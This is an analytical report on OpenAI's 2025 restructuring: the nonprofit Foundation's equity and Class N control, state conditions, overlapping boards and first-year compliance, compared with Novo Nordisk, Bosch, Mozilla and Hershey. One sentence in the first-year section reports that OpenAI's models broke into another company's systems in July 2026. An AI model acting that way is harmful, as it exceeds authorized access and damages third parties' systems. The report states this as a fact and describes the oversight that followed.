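Before October 2025, the nonprofit ran OpenAI's business and had a right to all profits above the caps. In the restructuring, it exchanged that right for a large block of shares and stopped running the business except on matters of safety. It kept the power to choose the company's directors. OpenAI has never published the numbers needed to judge whether the nonprofit got a good price. How much control it kept in practice depends on how willing the nonprofit's directors are to use their powers, and there are few public signs that they used them much in the first year.

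### The old claim on profits and the new one

Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit's main asset was its claim on all returns above the investors' caps. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's ordinary stake was only about 2%, according to 2023 reporting that Not for Private Gain cites.

The Foundation now holds ordinary shares instead. When the restructuring closed, it had 26% of the company, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%, according to OpenAI. The Foundation ended up with a larger share and more control than early reports had suggested. In January 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, the Financial Times reported a stake of about $30 billion, which Not for Private Gain puts at 9–19% of the company.

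Whether the new terms are better for the nonprofit depends on how much the company turns out to be worth. Suppose the caps limited investors and employees to a total of C, and the company turns out to be worth V. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was less than C. Under the new terms, it gets 0.26V. The old terms are better for the nonprofit if V is more than C/0.74, which is about $405 billion if C was $300 billion.

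| What the company turns out to be worth | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $950 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The $300 billion is only an example. OpenAI never published C, which could be much higher or lower. The investors who put in the first $100 million could have received 100 times their money, or $10 billion. If the same multiple had applied to the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024, those investors alone could have received $660 billion. Later investors presumably accepted lower caps, but outsiders don't know how low. If OpenAI turns out to be worth its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit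 will have gained from the exchange only if C was above $925 billion.

Putting today's valuation into the formula understates the nonprofit's old claim, because a valuation averages over good and bad futures. If OpenAI had an even chance of being worth nothing or $1 trillion, investors might value it at $500 billion, and the formula would put the old claim at $200 billion. But the nonprofit would have had an even chance of getting nothing or $700 billion, an average of $350 billion.

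Under the old terms, each new investor would have added to C, whereas each new share now reduces the Foundation's percentage. If all of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026 went into new shares, it diluted a 26% stake to about 22%.

The calculation also leaves out a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price has risen past that point. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. At that value, the old terms in the example pay $3.4 trillion more than the new ones, and the warrant would only be starting to pay out.

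The Foundation's tax return shows that it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot quotes. If those rights are the warrant, it added about a fifth to the value of the Foundation's stake. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The warrant does reward growth, but OpenAI says it depends on the share price after 15 years, so the Foundation gains nothing from reaching that price early.

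The best argument for the exchange is that the old claim might never have paid anything. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and it now has shares it can sell to fund grants. A charity that expects AGI soon could reasonably prefer money it can spend now. But the caps also limited how much investors and staff could gain from taking risks, and the Foundation's shares do not replace that protection.

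The campaigners Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. Their claim is probably too strong, because Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), and OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board. However, outsiders cannot check the work of Moelis or the advisers without knowing the caps and the size of the warrant.

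### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board has used its full power over the business once. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Fan and Nguyen recount in a Harvard law journal. Four of the six board members voted to remove him: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman himself and Brockman, the chair. Brockman did not know the meeting would take place, Fortune (2023) reported. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

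The directors gave no details in public, so staff and investors had to guess at their reasons. Mira Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, tried to rehire both men, and the board replaced her within days. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Many owned shares they expected to sell soon, so money was at stake as well as loyalty. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. D'Angelo stayed and is still on the board.

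It is unclear whether the board was defending the mission. Its statement did not mention safety, although ProMarket lists disregard for safety concerns among the board's complaints. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The episode is better evidence of the limits of the nonprofit's power. No court overruled the directors, and their legal authority was never in much doubt, but the company's main asset was its staff, who could leave.

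Investors learned from the crisis that their share of the profits didn't "translate into influence" (Fortune, 2023). One investor told the magazine that the board had not kept investors informed. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) describes the crisis as a stress test that "nearly ended the company". Less than a year after the crisis, investors could demand their money back if OpenAI did not restructure.

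OpenAI's leaders seem to have wanted the chief executive to be harder to dismiss. At the Musk trial, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, analysed bylaws that the company adopted in October 2025. Under these bylaws, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

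The new rule would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because all three directors who did not work for OpenAI (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) voted to remove him. The Foundation can also get around the rule by replacing the company's directors, but that extra step would give staff and investors time to organise, as they did in 2023.

### What control means now

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds it, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. This power doesn't depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. As Aguilar and Bracy point out, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board.

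Other shareholders can also remove directors, but they need two-thirds of the votes and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not for Private Gain. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, they would need about 90% of the remaining shares. Investors could therefore remove a few directors they thought cared too much about the mission, but the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

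The California Attorney General's agreement also requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval for several major steps, including selling the company, changing its stated mission and creating other shares that can vote on directors. Some shares issued in acquisitions are exempt.

| Decision | Nonprofit's power, 2019–2025 | Foundation's power since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business, such as pricing or lobbying | Full control, with the mission ahead of profit | None directly; the company's directors balance mission and profit |
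| Choosing directors | Full control | Sole power to appoint, shared power to remove |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Simple majority of its board | Only through the company's directors |
| Safety and security | Full control | Approval right, including the power to halt a release |
| What to do with AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right |
| Selling the company | Full control | Veto |

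The nonprofit's biggest loss of control was probably over AGI (fifth row). OpenAI used to say that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded them. The nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI at all. It lost that right in the restructuring, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. Not for Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss" but accepts that the right would have been hard to combine with a stock-market listing. The Foundation can still block an AGI system that it considers unsafe, but it has no direct say over a safe system that the company plans to sell in a way that benefits a few people far more than everyone else.

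The loss of authority over ordinary business also matters. The old company's operating agreement put the mission first in every decision, but the mission now comes first only on "safety and security issues", a phrase the agreements do not define. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, might count as a safety issue or as ordinary business. The Foundation's board could appoint directors who interpret the phrase broadly, but the agreements don't require it to.

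### The conditions set by California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 commitments. Delaware's Kathy Jennings described the talks as "a long and intensive negotiation". In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose.

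Most of the safety commitments depend on the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the Foundation's directors. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and it can require safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company has to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety practices. The details are in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not released.

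The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. But he can attend all its meetings, and he must receive everything its directors receive, including any further information on safety. This partly addresses the 2023 board's complaint that Altman had hindered its work by not being candid, though it would not help if executives misled both boards.

Other conditions are meant to keep the Foundation capable and the states informed. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Most of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's own board judges who qualifies. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers meet California's lawyers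 every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any weakening of its Class N rights.

The agreement gives California this notice but no express veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court. Both offices can do that. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office's statement identifies as "all of humanity". Not for Private Gain argues that the states' authority is now narrower because the nonprofit controls less of the business. It adds that the states may use their authority more, since they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

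### The same people on both boards

All these powers belong to a board that is almost the same as the one it oversees. After the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so most of the people deciding whether to replace the company's directors would be voting on their own seats. Their duty as Foundation directors is to the mission, but as company directors they must also consider shareholders, except on safety.

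OpenAI says it chose this arrangement to "avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know much more about it than outsiders would, and two boards that barely spoke could repeat the chaos of 2023. But the reasoning depends on the assumption that the mission and commercial success rarely conflict, and the Foundation's powers exist for cases where they do.

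The states gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and advised the US government. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October, dismisses this as "the bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after a summer of safety scandals. That may be partly true, but Christiano was a strong choice. Few people have more expertise in overseeing safety, which Not for Private Gain had asked for in a new director in 2025.

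His appointment changed the balance of the board less than one might expect. OpenAI had said that an existing director would move to serve only on the Foundation's board, but it added a new person instead. In July it had also appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, which raised the number of shared directors from seven to nine, out of eleven. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

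The *OpenAI Report Card* lists other possible conflicts of interest. It says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that does business with OpenAI. He has promised to stay out of decisions where he has a conflict. These ties don't prove that any director acted improperly, and people who know the AI industry well often have investments in it. Still, the ties make it harder to call some directors independent.

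### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain went through all 20 commitments and judged whether OpenAI had kept them.

| Verdict | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power over directors; the committee's power to stop releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Training for directors who sit on both boards; meetings with the states' lawyers |
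| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest rules and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission; support for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Too early to tell | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the first yearly report |

Christiano's appointment, which the assessment did not take into account, has since settled one of the last two. The table contains no proven breach. But for the largest group of commitments, the campaigners presumed OpenAI was complying because they had seen no evidence against it. Most of the relevant documents and meetings are private, so even a well-informed critic cannot say much about how the new structure works.

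The best evidence that the Foundation uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that OpenAI's managers had not resisted. This counts against the view of Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The evidence is still weak, because Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and the company may have lost little from delays its managers did not resist.

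The Foundation also seems poorly equipped to supervise a company with thousands of employees. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and had no chief executive as of September. Not For Private Gain found that it had hired people to make grants, but saw no sign that it employed anyone to help the part-time directors on the safety committee. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is consistent with the Foundation's hiring, but he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role.

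The agreement makes this partly the Foundation's responsibility. The company must provide whatever support the Foundation reasonably requests, and the Foundation makes the final decision about what is reasonable. If the committee lacks staff, either its directors have not asked for them or the company has not provided them. The first explanation seems more likely, since no dispute has become public.

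After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier warning signs. It asked OpenAI to explain this in its first yearly report and to state how it interprets "safety and security".

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its evidence on control largely overlaps with Not For Private Gain's. Its section on safety is weaker because it wrongly treats the new wording in OpenAI's tax return as a change of mission.

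In her November 2026 study, Lévesque doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. She compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". If she is right, the details of the 2025 agreements hardly matter. But "any" is too strong if Kolter's account is accurate, and his committee's power to delay a model comes from OpenAI's structure. It is fairer to say that their structures have not stopped any of the three companies from competing as hard as they can.

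OpenAI calls its arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". In its May 2025 letter defending its revised plan, it had told California that it was, and would remain, "fully compliant" with its legal obligations (OpenAI (2025)). California's attorney general has continued to scrutinize the company since the agreement. His office told EyesOnOpenAI that it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, and in September 2026 it announced that it was looking into the July break-in. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, but it shows that the state is prepared to use the authority it kept.

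### Does the Foundation have too much power?

Investors could make the opposite complaint, since they supply nearly all the money but a charity chooses every director and can stop the company from releasing its most valuable product. The Foundation could also sell its shares and keep its Class N stock, so it might one day control a company in which it had no financial stake. Aguilar and Bracy warned in July 2026 that shareholders could suffer if the Foundation's duty to the public conflicted with their returns. They asked the US securities regulator to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's listing until the company disclosed these risks.

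They campaign for stricter oversight of OpenAI and are not investors, so their concern for shareholders is partly tactical. They also overstate how unusual OpenAI is when they say Anthropic faces no comparable constraint. An independent trust can appoint most of Anthropic's directors, as Stokel-Walker notes, although Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. PitchBook's complaints, made from the investors' side, are more limited. It says investors cannot work out how much the warrant will dilute them because OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares. It also lists as risks that Altman has no disclosed equity and is the only executive on either board.

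Campaigners can say without contradiction that the Foundation is too weak to protect the public and strong enough to worry shareholders, because it has large powers on paper but has rarely used them. Investors appear to expect the Foundation to keep using them rarely. They bought shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and probably would not have paid that much if they thought the Foundation was likely to sacrifice much of their profit for the mission.

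A stock-market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation keeps its power to appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only its own board can decide to give that stock up. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the board of the company that wants to go public.

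## What do other foundation-owned companies show?

Foundations have controlled large businesses, including some publicly traded ones, for more than a century. A foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. Milton Hershey gave his American chocolate company to a charitable trust in 1918, and the company went public in 1927 with the trust in control. In their July 2026 article, Aguilar and Bracy call OpenAI's structure "unconventional and unprecedented", but only some of its terms are new.

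Foundation-owned companies can clearly succeed as businesses. It is less clear that foundations protect any purpose beyond the success of the company itself.

### Control with a minority of the shares

The usual method is to give some shares more votes than others. The foundation keeps the A shares, and outside investors buy B shares, which carry fewer votes each. If A shares make up a fraction *a* of all shares and each carries *k* times as many votes as a B share, together they carry a fraction *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*) of the votes.

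At Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, A shares are about 24% of the total, but each carries ten times as many votes as a B share. They therefore have about 76% of the votes (2.4 / (2.4 + 0.76)). At that ratio, a foundation needs only slightly more than one-eleventh of a company's capital to have a majority of the votes.

Sweden's Wallenberg foundations hold 23% of the investment company Investor AB but more than half of its votes, according to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018). Thomsen adds that in recent decades institutional investors have refused to buy newly issued low-vote shares. This makes it hard for a company with this structure to raise a lot of capital without weakening its foundation's control. OpenAI avoids the problem because its Foundation's control rests on the Class N stock.

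### Why Denmark and Germany have so many

Typically, a company's founder gives the shares to a foundation near the end of life, often because there are no suitable heirs. The gift is irrevocable. The foundation's charter requires its directors to look after the company, and good causes usually come second. For example, the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, requires the directors to secure the company's future and to support charity "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled".

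Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, quote this charter and explain how tax law encouraged such gifts. Until 1987, a Danish founder who gave shares to a foundation escaped inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes on them. Danish law also treats owning a business as a legitimate aim for a foundation. A government authority checks that foundations obey the law and their charters. It can replace their directors in extreme cases but cannot overrule business decisions. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations. Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% of Denmark's employment, half of its research and development, and 70% of its stock market's value.

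Many German founders also wanted to keep their companies intact, though Thomsen cites researchers who suspect other motives in some cases. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must let the workforce elect half of the supervisory board. The supermarket chains Aldi and Lidl have used family foundations in structures that avoid this rule.

In the United States, by contrast, a private foundation and the people connected to it have generally been limited since 1969 to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that exceeds the limit pays a tax of 10% of the excess, and then 200% if it doesn't sell in time. Congress feared that foundation managers would become so absorbed in running a business that they would neglect their charitable duties. The OpenAI Foundation is not subject to the limit because it files its taxes as a public charity rather than a private foundation,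 but Congress's concern applies to it equally.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation that used its votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk and holds 77% of the votes through a company called Novo Holdings. Under its charter, the foundation's two purposes are to provide a stable basis for its companies and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. In 2024 it awarded grants of roughly 10 billion kroner, or about $1.5 billion.

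In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the weight-loss drug market and appointed a new chief executive. The Foundation also wanted to replace much of the board, but the directors preferred to add a few people and keep some continuity. On 21 October, citing the Foundation's majority of votes, they said they would call a shareholders' meeting to elect a new board (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). Seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

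The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chaired the Foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016. Deccan Herald's *Who’s on Novo Nordisk’s board after major shakeup* listed him as not independent. One analyst called the change "a bit of a coup", according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma’s Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*. Sørensen disliked the word "coup", but told investors that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" for the long term. He planned to stay for two to three years and handed the chair of Novo Holdings to someone else.

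A foundation with a minority of the shares can therefore replace most of a board within weeks, and investors who own the other 72% can't stop it. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it had to back down when staff threatened to leave. The difference may be partly that the Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened to make the company more successful, which gave staff and investors less reason to revolt. Its success is weak evidence of what would happen if a foundation tried to make its company give up profits.

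### Bosch: a charity without votes

The charity Robert Bosch Stiftung owns about 94% of the German engineering company Bosch but has no say in running it, because it has transferred its votes to a separate trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG. Bosch says the trust's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. The Bosch family has arranged to give almost all of its remaining shares to charity. According to the Robert Bosch Stiftung, the family will keep 0.001% of the capital, with around 7% of the votes.

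The founder, Robert Bosch, died in 1942. His will described three possible ownership structures and left his executors to choose one, according to stewards.gr, a site that promotes this kind of ownership. In 1964 the charity took over most of the family's shares, and a separate body received the votes. Thomsen thinks tax was probably one reason for this split, because the state of Baden-Württemberg exempts a charitable foundation only if it stays out of its company's management.

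The charity is funded by dividends, which amount to well under 1% of Bosch's sales, and the company keeps most of its profits to invest. This has helped Bosch plan for the long term, but the company still announced about 13,000 further job cuts in its car-parts business in September 2025.

Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* presents the separation as an advantage. It quotes Hans Merkle, a former head of the company, who said in 1972 that the charity could serve the public "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such". This makes sense for a company that sells power tools and car parts to pay for good causes. But the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to question the company's practices when they threaten safety. Bosch more closely resembles the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 and later withdrew, under which the nonprofit would have become rich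 but lost control of the company.

### Mozilla: full ownership and one big customer

The Mozilla Foundation is a California charity whose purpose is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone. It owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. The Corporation has no outside shareholders, so it can put its earnings back into its products or pass them to the Foundation.

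Most of Mozilla's money comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes Chrome, the world's most popular browser. Mozilla switched its default in the United States to Yahoo in 2014 and back to Google in 2017, but it needed a search company's money either way.

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. The US Justice Department asked the court to ban such payments. Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified against a ban in May 2025. He said that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from Google, which would mean Google supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue. He warned that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. In September 2025, Mehta barred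 exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement.

Muhlheim had a reasonable case, because Firefox is one of the few browsers that doesn't depend on software from Google or Apple, and losing it would have made the internet less open. But a charity devoted to an open internet was now defending payments that had helped a monopolist. The foundation's full ownership protected Mozilla from outside shareholders, but Mozilla still depended on Google as a customer.

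Since 2019, Mozilla's Firefox browser has blocked many advertising trackers by default, even though Google, Mozilla's main source of revenue, earns most of its money from advertising. This is a real sign of independence, but Google kept paying, so Mozilla has not had to choose between its principles and that revenue.

### Hershey: a state that stopped a charity

The Hershey Trust supports a boarding school for children from low-income families. Under a 1909 deed, its duty is to the school, not to Hershey's shareholders, according to Fortune (2016). In 2002 the trust owned 31% of the company's common shares and had 77% of the votes, Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale* reported. More than half of the trust's $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey stock, a risky position for a fund that had to house and teach nearly 1,300 pupils. In July the trust said it was looking into selling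 its controlling stake to meet its duty to diversify, Education Week (2002) reported.

Former pupils, local residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, objected. A year earlier, Fisher himself had proposed that the trust diversify, according to Chief Marketer's *Hershey Purchase Melts in Wrigley’s Hands*. He now asked a court to block the sale because it could do "irreparable harm" to the town of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. Judge Warren Morgan issued a temporary injunction.

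On 17 September the trust gave up the sale and turned down a bid of about $12 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Hershey's shares fell 13%. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reports that Morgan lifted the injunction because there was no longer a sale to stop, but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell.

Fisher's intervention shows that a state can overrule a charity that controls a company. It is less clear that he protected the charity's purpose, because the trust existed to benefit the school and his main argument was about the town. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick later cited the episode as evidence that foundation ownership is inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the wider market over the four years around the episode.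 This suggests the company did well under the trust, but it doesn't answer the concern about the school's finances. In 2016 Hershey stock still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, and Sitkoff told Fortune (2016) that this was a "needless risk".

### What researchers have found

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have done much of the statistical research on foundation-owned companies. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 such companies in Denmark and compared them with about 50,000 others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) matched listed foundation-owned companies around the world with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. Thomsen's 2018 review covers earlier research, including the growth figures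 below.

| Measure | Sample | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | Denmark, 2003–2012 | 30% | 10% |
| Share of assets financed by owners' capital and not debt | Denmark, 2003–2012 | 52% | 42% |
| Yearly growth | Denmark, 2000–2012 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Yearly operating profit as a share of assets | 296 listed companies worldwide, 2001–2020 | 12.1% | 10.0% |

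The high survival figures partly reflect how foundations come to own companies. A founder typically hands over a company that is already well established, so companies that fail early never join the foundation-owned group. To allow for this, Thomsen and colleagues looked at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. This is a better comparison, but it counts takeovers as well as bankruptcies. A foundation that refuses to sell its company will keep it going longer even if it runs it no better than another owner would.

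At these rates, a foundation-owned company would grow by about 76% in twelve years, and a company with other owners by about 118%. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid big acquisitions because they don't want to dilute their control or borrow heavily.

The evidence on profits is mixed. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had a clear advantage, even after controlling for factors such as age and debt. Earlier Danish research found that large foundation-owned companies were more profitable than their peers and small ones were less profitable, and some German studies found lower returns. Founders rarely leave a failing business to a foundation, so any advantage might reflect how well the companies were already doing. Schröder and Thomsen answer that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, long enough for an early lead to fade.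 But they do not claim that foundation ownership causes higher profits in general. Several foundations that own companies, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, helped pay for the research, which is a reason for some caution.

Thomsen's review also cites a more direct test, which compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. Performance did not change significantly after the switch, so foundation ownership seems neither to help nor to hurt performance. However, only six of the 17 Danish savings associations that became foundation-controlled banks after 1988 survived to 2009. Hansmann and Thomsen report that observers partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors.

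Almost all of this research measures commercial results. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes one exception, a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings combine many policies and practices, so they can't show whether a company would give up a profitable product if its foundation's purpose required it.

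### How OpenAI compares

| | Novo Nordisk | Bosch | Mozilla | Hershey (2002) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's share of the capital | 28% | 94% | 100% | 31% | 26% in October 2025, since diluted |
| Who controls the company | The foundation, with 77% of votes | A separate trust, with about 93% of votes | The foundation | The trust, with 77% of votes | The Foundation, which appoints the directors |
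| Independence of the charity's board | Its chair also chairs the company, temporarily | The charity stays out of the business | Separate boards, though one person long chaired both | A separate trust board | Nine of eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
| Need for outside capital | Low | Low | No shareholders, but dependent on Google | Low | Very high |
| Is the product the mission? | Partly | No | Largely | No | Yes |
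| Main outside supervisor | Danish foundation authority | Tax authorities | California's attorney general | Pennsylvania's attorney general and a court | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

Owning a large stake in a company is evidently not enough to protect its purpose. Bosch's charity has no control over the company despite owning nearly all of it, and Mozilla's charity owns its entire company but relies on a competitor's money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, however, has used its power decisively with a stake about as large as the OpenAI Foundation's.

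OpenAI differs most from the successful cases in its need for capital. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can finance much of their own growth. OpenAI can't do this, because it expects a large cash shortfall over the rest of the decade. Investors can refuse to buy its shares if they dislike what the Foundation does. Mozilla's experience suggests that a funder can influence an organisation that depends on its money without holding any votes.

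OpenAI's overlapping boards are also a weakness by the standards of Hansmann and Thomsen's study of 110 Danish foundation-owned companies. They scored each company on how clearly it was separate from its foundation, along with related features such as outside shareholders and a charitable purpose. Companies with higher scores tended to be more profitable. A company earned the point for separate boards only if it shared no more than two directors with its foundation, and OpenAI shares nine. They suggest that directors judge a company more objectively from a distance. Their evidence concerns profits, but distance should matter even more when a foundation may have to act against its company's commercial interests. Sørensen treated his double role at Novo Nordisk as an emergency measure, whereas OpenAI presents its shared directors as good governance.

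Foundations that own companies also usually have a different purpose from OpenAI's. Hempel's directors serve their charter by making the paint company secure. OpenAI's mission concerns what AGI does for humanity, and in some circumstances it could require the Foundation to delay OpenAI's best product or help a competitor. None of the four cases involves a sacrifice that large. The long success of Danish foundations is therefore good evidence that investors can accept a charity in control, but weak evidence that the OpenAI Foundation will put its mission first.

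Outside supervision can help, as the states' role in OpenAI's restructuring showed. But the Hershey case shows that an elected attorney general may equate the public interest with local jobs. OpenAI is a large employer in California, and a decision that benefits humanity could hurt the state's economy.

The OpenAI Foundation also shares the Hershey Trust's financial problem. Nearly all its wealth is in one company, so stopping a valuable product would leave it less money for grants. Unlike the Hershey Trust, it can diversify without giving up control. If it sold some of its shares, it would lose less money by stopping a product, though the company would still need investors willing to accept that decision.

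## Do free access and charitable giving amount to benefit for all?

Most of what OpenAI says it does for humanity comes through its product, and a smaller part through the Foundation's grants. One of the three goals Altman and Pachocki list for the company is to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, which changed lives because of what people did with it. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) says it makes ChatGPT free because everyone should be able to take part in the opportunities AI creates. On this view, OpenAI carries out its mission whenever it gives another person access to capable AI.

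But people can have a tool without being better off. A translator might use ChatGPT every day and still earn less, because clients use it too. People can also gain from AI as users while owning none of the wealth it creates and having no say in how companies develop it.

| | What OpenAI offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A free chatbot in most countries | Unlimited use, and any use for people who are offline |
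| Benefit | Help with study, writing, health and work | Good evidence on who ends up worse off |
| A share of the wealth | The Foundation's stake and its grants | Any claim that an individual could enforce |
| A share in decisions | Surveys and consultations | A vote or a veto |

The history of electricity shows why it matters whether people own and govern a service or only receive it. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had power but only about one in ten farms did, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered customers. The federal government then lent money to cooperatives, which farmers owned and whose boards they elected. OpenAI's users have no such ownership or vote.

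### Who can use ChatGPT

In February 2026 OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, up from 800 million the previous October, and that about 50 million of them subscribed. A little over three years after its launch, ChatGPT was reaching roughly one in nine people worldwide, a scale few charities have ever matched, and more than 90% of its users paid nothing.

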